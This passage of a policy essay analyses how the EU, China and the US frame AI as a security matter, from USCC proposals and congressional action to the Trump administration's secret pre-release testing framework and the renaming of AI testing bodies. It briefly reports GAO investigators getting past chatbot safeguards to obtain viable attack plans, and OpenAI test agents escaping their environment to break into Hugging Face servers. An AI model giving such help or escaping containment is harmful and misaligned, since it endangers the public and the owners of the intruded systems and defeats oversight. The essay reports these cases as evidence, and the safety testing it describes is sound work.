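Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify before sale, the United States as a system whose faults each sector must manage, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct international agreement even among governments that sincerely wanted one.

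The last row of the table, based on the published counts, weakens the American result. Because the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Employment", for example, occurs 16 times in the American texts and appears in 240 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two terms closest to "safety", appear in 15 windows each, so each must occur only once. The claim that American officials understand safety as sound engineering is therefore based on two words, perhaps in the same sentence. The European result is much firmer, since "health" occurs 83 times and "safety" appears in nearly three quarters of the windows containing it.

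The Chinese result is partly a matter of translation. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it will connect technical subjects with political ones more readily than either English word. The result may still be valid, since an official who has one word for a reliable model and a secure state may find it easier to treat them as one problem. But the network alone cannot show how much of the connection comes from the way officials govern and how much comes from the language.

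Guo and Zhang also assume that governments have already securitized AI, and ask what happened next. Their network of terms from American documents gives little support to that assumption. Its most connected terms include privacy, discrimination and bias, and none of its main terms refers to an enemy. This looks like riskification or ordinary regulation, at least in the documents they chose. They acknowledge that officials may not carry out a policy as written. Some of the contrast may also come from comparing different kinds of document, since a law on product safety, a presidential order and a diplomatic proposal have different purposes.

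### Security inside European regulation

The European texts say little about armies because the European Commission has few powers over external security. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it left military uses out. Mügge (2023) argues in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* that security entered the regulation anyway.

Other scholars had noticed European governments pursuing security through regulation, for instance by making companies protect their computer systems. Mügge describes the reverse, in which security becomes a reason for rules that used to be about trade, competition or safe products. He deliberately uses "securitization" loosely, to mean any shift towards seeing a technology as relevant to security, even if it involves no threat to survival or exceptional measure.

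Mügge's most concrete example is facial recognition. The Commission proposed to ban most systems that identify people remotely in public places, with exceptions for some police work. Privacy campaigners and members of the European Parliament objected, and the dispute was unresolved when Mügge wrote in 2022. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept exceptions, though police generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Legislators wrote the ban and the exceptions into the same law after a long public argument. Someone who cares about privacy may think the exceptions are a mistake, but police who stay within them do not set aside any rule that would otherwise bind them.

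The second pressure Mügge describes came from abroad. EU officials had presented their approach as "human-centric", distinct from both American deference to companies and Chinese state surveillance. Many American writers on strategy considered this a delusion and wanted Europe to join an alliance to contain China's technological rise. Mügge thought that such an alliance would bring American and European rules closer together, restrict knowledge sharing with everyone else, and leave the EU less room for rules of its own. The size of the European market would also give the EU less leverage in negotiations if military strength became more important. Mügge was forecasting the effects of successful securitization, and he left open whether it would happen.

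Mügge also identifies a commercial motive. AI changes so quickly that officials depend on companies to tell them what it can do, and sometimes even what they need to know. A company with a plausible story about security can then sell governments technology they don't need, or push for rules that serve the company. Commercial interest would then explain both the security language and the measure that followed it.

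### China: mobilization, development or control

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that China's central government is the main securitizing actor and that it presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He thinks this language works because of China's historical anxieties about technology and the regime's concern for its own security, and that great-power competition has strengthened it.

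This differs from the standard Copenhagen case, in which a leader invokes survival to get permission to break a rule. In Zeng's account, Beijing mostly wants to mobilize effort on AI. It is also harder to tell whether officials accept the security framing, since a provincial official can hardly reject a national strategy in public. Provincial spending on AI would be better evidence of acceptance than officials' use of the slogans. Zeng expects the strategy to have a downside, because an inward-looking technological nationalism could seriously harm the industry that Beijing wants to build.

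The timing of China's AI plans is a reason not to give this language too much credit for them. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2021), Zeng questioned the common belief that Beijing commands Chinese AI. Provinces and private companies had made AI plans before the central government announced a national strategy in 2017, so the strategy cannot have started those plans, though it may have brought them more money. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the period from 2017 to early 2020 as one of state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. Either fear of falling behind a rival or simply a desire for economic growth could explain this approach.

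In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng found that official talk about AI combined the outlook of international capital with that of a developmental state, which takes charge of economic growth. A comparison to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, can accompany a plan for industry even though it sounds like a warning about survival. The same is true of some American references to the Manhattan Project.

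*Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) describes a much earlier and broader change, a "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy that began in 2012, five years before the national AI strategy. If that is right, AI came under a security approach that already covered all of science and technology, and speeches about AI in particular explain rather little about how it became a security issue.

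### Did measures follow from the language?

Of these studies, Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) comes closest to tracing a sequence from alarm to government action. Zeng argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders afraid of losing ground to the United States and of losing control over ideology at home. They responded with rules on generative AI while continuing to build up China's own systems. The later success of the Chinese company DeepSeek caused similar anxiety in Washington. Zeng calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer looks threatening to the other.

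China's approach to regulating AI predates ChatGPT, though fear of ChatGPT may well have shaped the rules China issued in 2023. In November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator issued rules that required service providers to label synthetic images, audio and text. Labels, content and service providers are among the terms with the highest eigenvector centrality in Guo and Zhang's Chinese network. Officials who had long controlled online content probably extended familiar methods to a new product, much as one would expect from Bigo's work on security professionals.

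For the United States, the coding study measures language but does not comparably measure what governments did afterwards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI as a risk because they expect this to produce more lasting cooperation than naming enemies. That may be good advice, but it is based on their reading of the theory, not on their counts. The consequences they mention include a larger role for the Department of Homeland Security, which is an ordinary change in who handles a subject, and the USCC's proposal for a Manhattan Project, which is itself official language.

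The two documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells contrast most sharply also fit poorly with the idea that threatening language leads to exceptional measures. The security commission wrote at length about China, yet its final report proposed ordinary remedies. Biden's order used the vocabulary of risk and regulation, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reasonably compare this duty to the rules for medicines and aircraft, but Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Judging by the word counts, a reader would have expected the commission's report, not Biden's order, to use a wartime law.

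## Whether Congress, companies and the public accepted the claim

Congress and the AI companies could have refused the USCC's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, since Congress would have had to fund it and the companies would have had to do the work. Voters had a less direct say, through the legislators they elect. Each of these three audiences accepted part of what it heard about China.

### The AGI programme in Congress

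The AGI programme came first among the 32 recommendations that the commission sent to Congress in November 2024, MeriTalk reported. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, later told Axios that he had asked his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Such caution can be sensible, but it removes the need for evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, since someone who expects a surprise also expects to see nothing beforehand. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said that there were risks the country would have to confront, and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

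The proposal gave legislators little to vote on. Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission had offered no specific investment strategies, and Kuiken said the commission had left the contracts to the executive branch. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the administration. Congress does not appear to have created or funded the programme since then.

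Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI steering committee. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee there, and the U.S. Senate (2025) referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. By December, negotiators from both chambers had put a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, into the annual defence policy bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The defence bill became law on 18 December. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

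The steering committee's members are senior defence officials. Lawfare lists their tasks as forecasting how AI will develop, assessing adversaries' progress, and writing policies to reduce risk. The act that created the committee also told the National Security Agency to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Guidance is a much weaker measure than the guarded sites and security clearances that Aschenbrenner wanted. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, counted the committee among its policy wins. Legislators could support it out of fear of China or of AI itself, which probably helped it pass. Congress had accepted that AGI was worth planning for, but planning under a duty to report to legislators is riskification at most.

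USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, but an AGI programme is no longer among them. The closest is a national "Quantum First" goal for 2030. The commission warned that being first in quantum computing could have "irreversible strategic consequences", and said it presumed that China was racing and probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had made the same argument about AGI. On AI, the commission turned to more specific controls. It wanted tracking technology in export-controlled chips, and it wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

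One of the 28 recommendations, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the commission may have repeated its AGI proposal in secret. If it did, members of Congress with access could accept the proposal, but outside experts could not challenge it.

USCC published its next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026. Its technology chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from chips to finished models. In August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) mentions no AGI programme in its summary of the 30 new recommendations, though it could have left one out. It mentions a proposal for independent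 safety assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data.

### The threats that Congress did accept

Many legislators who never took up the AGI programme were ready to treat Chinese technology as dangerous. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The House intelligence committee had warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid to remove it. The chairmen thought Chinese models were spreading in the same way and for the same reasons.

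The chairmen asked for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and for their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The joint report has a classified annex, but its main findings are public, and a government does not suspend a rule by choosing which software to buy. The chairmen warned of dependence on a hostile supplier, which is a serious danger but does not threaten the nation's existence.

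Race language can lead to even milder requests. Senator Tom Cotton wrote in a 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that America would win the AI race by offering cheap, efficient models alongside the most advanced ones. He cited the commission's paper on China's open models. His request is closer to advice about which models to offer than to a call for emergency powers.

Chip sales to China are a better test of acceptance, because acting on the claim would have meant forgoing sales. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.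 The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Officials who believed that losing the AI race would end the nation would be unlikely to approve such sales, although some people argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

Congress was more alarmed than the president about China's access to advanced chips. After a scandal in November over suspected Chinese espionage involving an associate of Huang, members of both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the next defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding restrictions. Such restrictions would reduce the executive's discretion by statute, whereas securitization theory usually predicts that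 a security claim will give the executive more power.

The argument that America must outrun China was less successful when its supporters used it against regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which backers said the country needed to avoid losing an arms race, but the moratorium did not become law. The House vote is weak evidence that members accepted the argument, because the moratorium was part of a very large budget bill that they had other reasons to support.

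### Demands for safety rules in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 legislators were also asking about dangers from American AI. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator, had requested an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO released the results on 18 November (MeriTalk, 2026). Its investigators had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. They randomly assigned two of the four to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

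The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It also accepted Anthropic's point that the tests were too few to be statistically significant or to rank the platforms. Investigators had drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT. The tests therefore show that skilled people can defeat the safeguards, but not how much more those people could do with the AI systems than without them.

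Hassan's warning shows that fear of mass casualties does not have to push a subject out of ordinary deliberation. She said that without legislation it was a question of "when – not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. This is at least as alarming as anything in the commission's 2024 recommendation, but she asked Congress to pass a law. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing on AI. The GAO withheld its prompts and methods but published enough for companies to dispute its conclusions.

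Other members were preparing bills. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand safety incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in force. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious AI failures and advise Congress on them.

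Democrats also questioned the administration's conduct. House members opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family had affected his decisions on chips. Five senators demanded to know why Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after he resigned. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take work away from their own committees. Legislators who expect a national emergency do not usually argue over which committee gets the work, so the dispute suggests that AI was still a normal political subject in Congress.

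### What the companies asked for

AI companies are an unusually powerful audience because they employ the researchers and own most of the computers that a national project would need. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on what became the AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined submissions from four of the largest developers and concluded that the industry had thoroughly adopted the language of national security.

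OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon wrote that open markets and policies that encourage technological change best serve economic and national security. Anthropic asked for a government-wide effort to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

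Abiri calls the reasoning behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks that security language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". That is a fair warning about where the argument can lead, but in the passages he quotes from their submissions, the companies do not present the choice as one of national survival. They wrote about leadership, competition and security, and mostly asked the government not to make rules or to replace state rules with national ones, either of which Congress could do by an ordinary vote.

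Some of the requests also fit badly with the idea of a sacrifice. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, and OpenAI wanted the government to share classified information about threats. Both companies used national security to justify more government involvement in safety, although a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

Commercial interest can explain much of this, without any fear for the nation. Abiri notes that when the Senate questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, about privacy in 2018, he had prepared the argument that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese rivals. Abiri also cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulation became too strict, a threat that did not depend on Chinese competition. Companies evidently ask for lighter rules whether or not they can use the security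 argument, though it may have made officials more willing to listen.

By late 2026 the same companies had changed their tone. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on reducing catastrophic risks and himself wants a slowdown, described the companies that autumn as "begging" for time to test their models. Trump opposed pacing the frontier and any binding regulation of AI.

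A company that believed coming second to China would end the United States would be unlikely to ask to slow down. Its leaders might ask if they expected China to slow down too, or if they feared their own systems more than China's. They might also want a slowdown that kept smaller competitors behind. By then the president was still making the case for racing, but the companies' leaders were no longer simply repeating it, whatever their motives.

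### Polls and the November elections

Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He names no pollster and gives no dates, samples or exact wording, so small differences between the figures mean little, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

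The question behind the first result, as Wiblin phrases it, sets safety rules against speed and does not mention China. Someone who wants careful development might answer differently if the pollster added that China could take the lead as a result. The figure is good evidence that the public does not value speed for its own sake, but it does not show how many people would reject the claim about national survival if they heard it.

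The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and they take this as an apparent mandate to act on AI. Wiblin is more cautious, ranking AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing against Trump's party.

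Neither judgement shows that voters rejected a security claim. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many candidates had promised to address, and people may oppose a data centre near their homes because of its electricity use without having a view on AGI. A voter who wanted tougher action against China could also have said that AI mattered. Whatever the voters' reasons, the result gives more power to legislators who want safety rules.

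### Whose agreement the measures needed

Congress was plainly the audience for the USCC's programme, and it did not fund it. If the recommendation was a securitizing move, it failed. Executive measures are harder to judge, because a president acting under existing law may need only officials to carry out his orders and companies to cooperate.

Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from formal support. Blair at least sought formal support through a vote in Parliament, but an American president using powers that Congress granted long ago may not need a new vote. To stop him by statute, legislators would have to pass a new law and probably override his veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 and 259 seats, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. A majority could therefore oppose a measure for years while it stayed in force,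 and their failure to end it would not mean they had accepted it.

Wiblin points out that Congress has other ways to resist. It can question company staff under oath or attach conditions to defence and spending bills, which are hard for a president to veto. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials. These methods are slow, and the new members take their seats only in January 2027, so public disagreement may take a long time to affect a measure that officials adopted in a few weeks.

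To judge whether securitization succeeded, an analyst should use the legal authority for each measure to identify who could have refused it, before looking at who accepted it. Otherwise the analyst can always count whoever agreed, such as a small group of officials, as the audience, and no securitizing move could ever fail. Commerce Department officials had the power to refuse chip sales, and their approvals suggest that they did not treat the race as a matter of survival.

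Sometimes the officials who describe a threat also approve the response. They then don't have to persuade anyone else, so securitization theory's account of a speaker and an audience explains very little. Bigo's account of security professionals, who apply their usual methods to new subjects, may explain more. An unpublished framework for testing AI models could arise this way if officials wrote it and a few companies agreed to take part.

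## Secret testing rules and the bodies that review frontier AI

Since August 2026 the Trump administration has had written rules for examining frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before their release, but it has refused to publish the rules. By that month the government's AI testing centre had also stopped publishing its results. These are the best current examples supporting the argument that a security framing takes AI safety out of public view, though officials may have had other reasons for secrecy.

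### How the testing order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and first gave it to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. The announcement led to Trump's order on AI testing, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

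Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the original proposal gave the government 90 days to review a model and the final version gave it 30. Concern about the race therefore seems to have cut the review period by two thirds. The cut is better evidence that competitive language affected safety review than anything known about the secrecy, although the draft may also have changed for unannounced reasons.

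In Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in full, Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Trump also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. He did not describe the framework as classified.

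The designation depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that its developer could not reliably control, would not be covered for that reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent move away from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The framework may also cover other dangers, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

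### Seven pages that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It is seven pages long and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that it was complete and implied that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin reported that day in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

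Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. At the briefing, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not invited would have to decide whether to join a review without having read its terms.

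The framework reportedly leaves out openly released models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes it as a review of models whose code stays private, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. One would expect a safety review to take particular care over open models, because if a danger appears later, a developer can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

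In an October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers or who has access to it. He also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose institute tests American models before their release.

Companies do not have to say whether they took part in the testing, and neither they nor the government has to release the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". The officials who examined the model have given no comparable public account.

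### Whether a company can decline

The review is formally voluntary. Trump wrote in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nonetheless describes the order as voluntary only "in form", because the order builds a substantial system of classified tests and review before release.

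Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls this system de facto licensing. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thinks any company that saw what happened to Anthropic will understand that a government request is not really optional.

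People with quite different politics have described the administration's approach as de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lee (2026) had reached that conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

The description fits the events of June better than the framework, which did not yet exist then. No company is publicly known to have refused a review after August and suffered for it. Acting without a required licence is illegal, but no known rule forbids a company from releasing a model that the government has not reviewed. Conner also sees a "stark contradiction" between the order's rejection of licensing and the use of export controls against Anthropic. But Trump rejected licensing only under that section of the order,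 and he preserved the powers that agencies already had. His promise was narrower than it sounded, so companies have good reason not to rely on it.

The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, warned that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Whether the framework gives the government too much power or too little depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which the published order does not explain.

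Conner objects to unpublished rules that officials apply as they choose. Under such rules, he writes, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. But he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

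### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. The group sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the companies involved and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order created for reporting and repairing software weaknesses. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold for covering a model.

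The group argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme it has not seen and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It also made a safety argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluation groups published their own reconstruction. But researchers trying to prevent another such failure could not tell whether the government's review tested for it.

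Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) also says that California legislators faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The group asked for the records by the end of September because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and rules disclosed after a normal lawsuit might already be out of date.

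The White House science office released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had been involved, but contained essentially nothing about how the government tests a model or what happens if it fails.

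Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full, saying it could not separate out any part for release.

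The letter came with an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny summarized the index. One record is the framework. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, dated three days after the cancelled signing, which the government cited as the record that covers the programme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have a model early. They begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before the rules for doing so were finished.

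The government claimed that disclosing the framework and the partner messages could do "grave damage to national security", citing an exemption for properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, which agencies can sometimes do even after a request, or the official may have spoken loosely. The government also cited a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it, which seems an awkward fit for rules the government wrote itself. Its further claim that the framework is part of internal deliberation would be harder to defend if officials had given companies the same text.

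A judge can examine these claims. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), as summarized by the Justice Department, a federal court found that an intelligence office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" to justify similar secrecy. Courts give agencies special deference on national security, but that court said deference did not mean acquiescence. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the framework when it reported on 6 November, and none appears to have followed.

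### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The United States already had a body for testing frontier models. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

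The institute had no power to compel companies to cooperate, and the Congressional Research Service notes that its agreements with them did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In late 2024 the institute still chose to release joint reports with its British counterpart on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. Its successors could stop publishing results without breaking those agreements.

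Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and Kelly left soon afterwards. In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to keep testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also to assess foreign AI systems. In September 2025 it published a study that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre was therefore still publishing after it dropped "safety" from its name, although a report critical of a Chinese rival was probably the easiest kind to release.

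The Commerce Department hired a new director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director as well. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

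On 8 November, the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The report does not show that anyone in the White House changed or suppressed a test result. Critics fear that this could happen, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre could benefit from both, as its annual budget is $10 million. But an informal arrangement is harder to supervise than a formal one, because there may be no written order for Congress to review.

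Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice links these changes to a security framing. He told the Associated Press that Trump's choice of an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official for the Super Intelligence Force shows a push to treat model safety as a security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He may be right about where policy is heading, but the Force dates from October, after the centre had gone quiet.

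The June order is a more plausible cause. It made the NSA responsible for deciding which models were dangerous enough to review, did not mention CAISI, and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The work moved from an agency used to publishing standards to one used to keeping secrets. But the order may not be the cause either. CAISI was small and had lost two directors in a few months, so it could have stopped publishing because nobody had the authority or time to approve a report.

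On 3 December six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the administration to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could find problems that a company's own staff missed. But companies can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them, which makes these evaluators a poor replacement for a government centre that reports to the public.

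### Britain's change of name

Britain also dropped the word "safety" when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. It would work more closely with defence scientists and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

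The institute continued to publish, and in December 2025 it released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests of frontier systems. The report covered cyber skills, biology and chemistry, and the strength of the safeguards that companies put on their models. It described how capabilities were changing without disclosing the institute's most dangerous test questions.

A government can therefore put security in a testing body's name, bring it closer to defence and police work, and still let it report in public. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the British institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget and the two governments have different relations with the companies, most of which are American. The British institute might also have published on more subjects if it had kept its old name. Germany's National Security Council approved another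 AI Security Institute in June 2026 (LawAI, 2026). It is too new to show whether a body approved by a security council will publish less.

### What officials have good reason to hide

The White House has defended some of the secrecy by saying that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is reasonable, because a detailed hacking test could teach attackers or show them which tasks a model does well. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to pass without making it safer. Reviewers may also learn details of a model's design that competitors and foreign spies would want. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract hackers.

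Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. The government says it took them from confidential customer lists companies had submitted. A thief might also use a complete list to find a hospital or bank that already had a powerful model and was easier to break into than its developer. But early access is valuable, and without the names nobody can tell whether officials gave it to friends. Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and perhaps the number in each industry, without identifying every organization.

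The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the review.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact thresholds | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train for them | Check whether the tests are sound |
| Results for each model | They may reveal weaknesses nobody has repaired | Tell whether a released model passed |
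| Names of trusted partners | Customer confidentiality and the risk of theft | Look for favouritism |
| Criteria for partners | Some may reveal weak points in infrastructure | Apply, or challenge a refusal |
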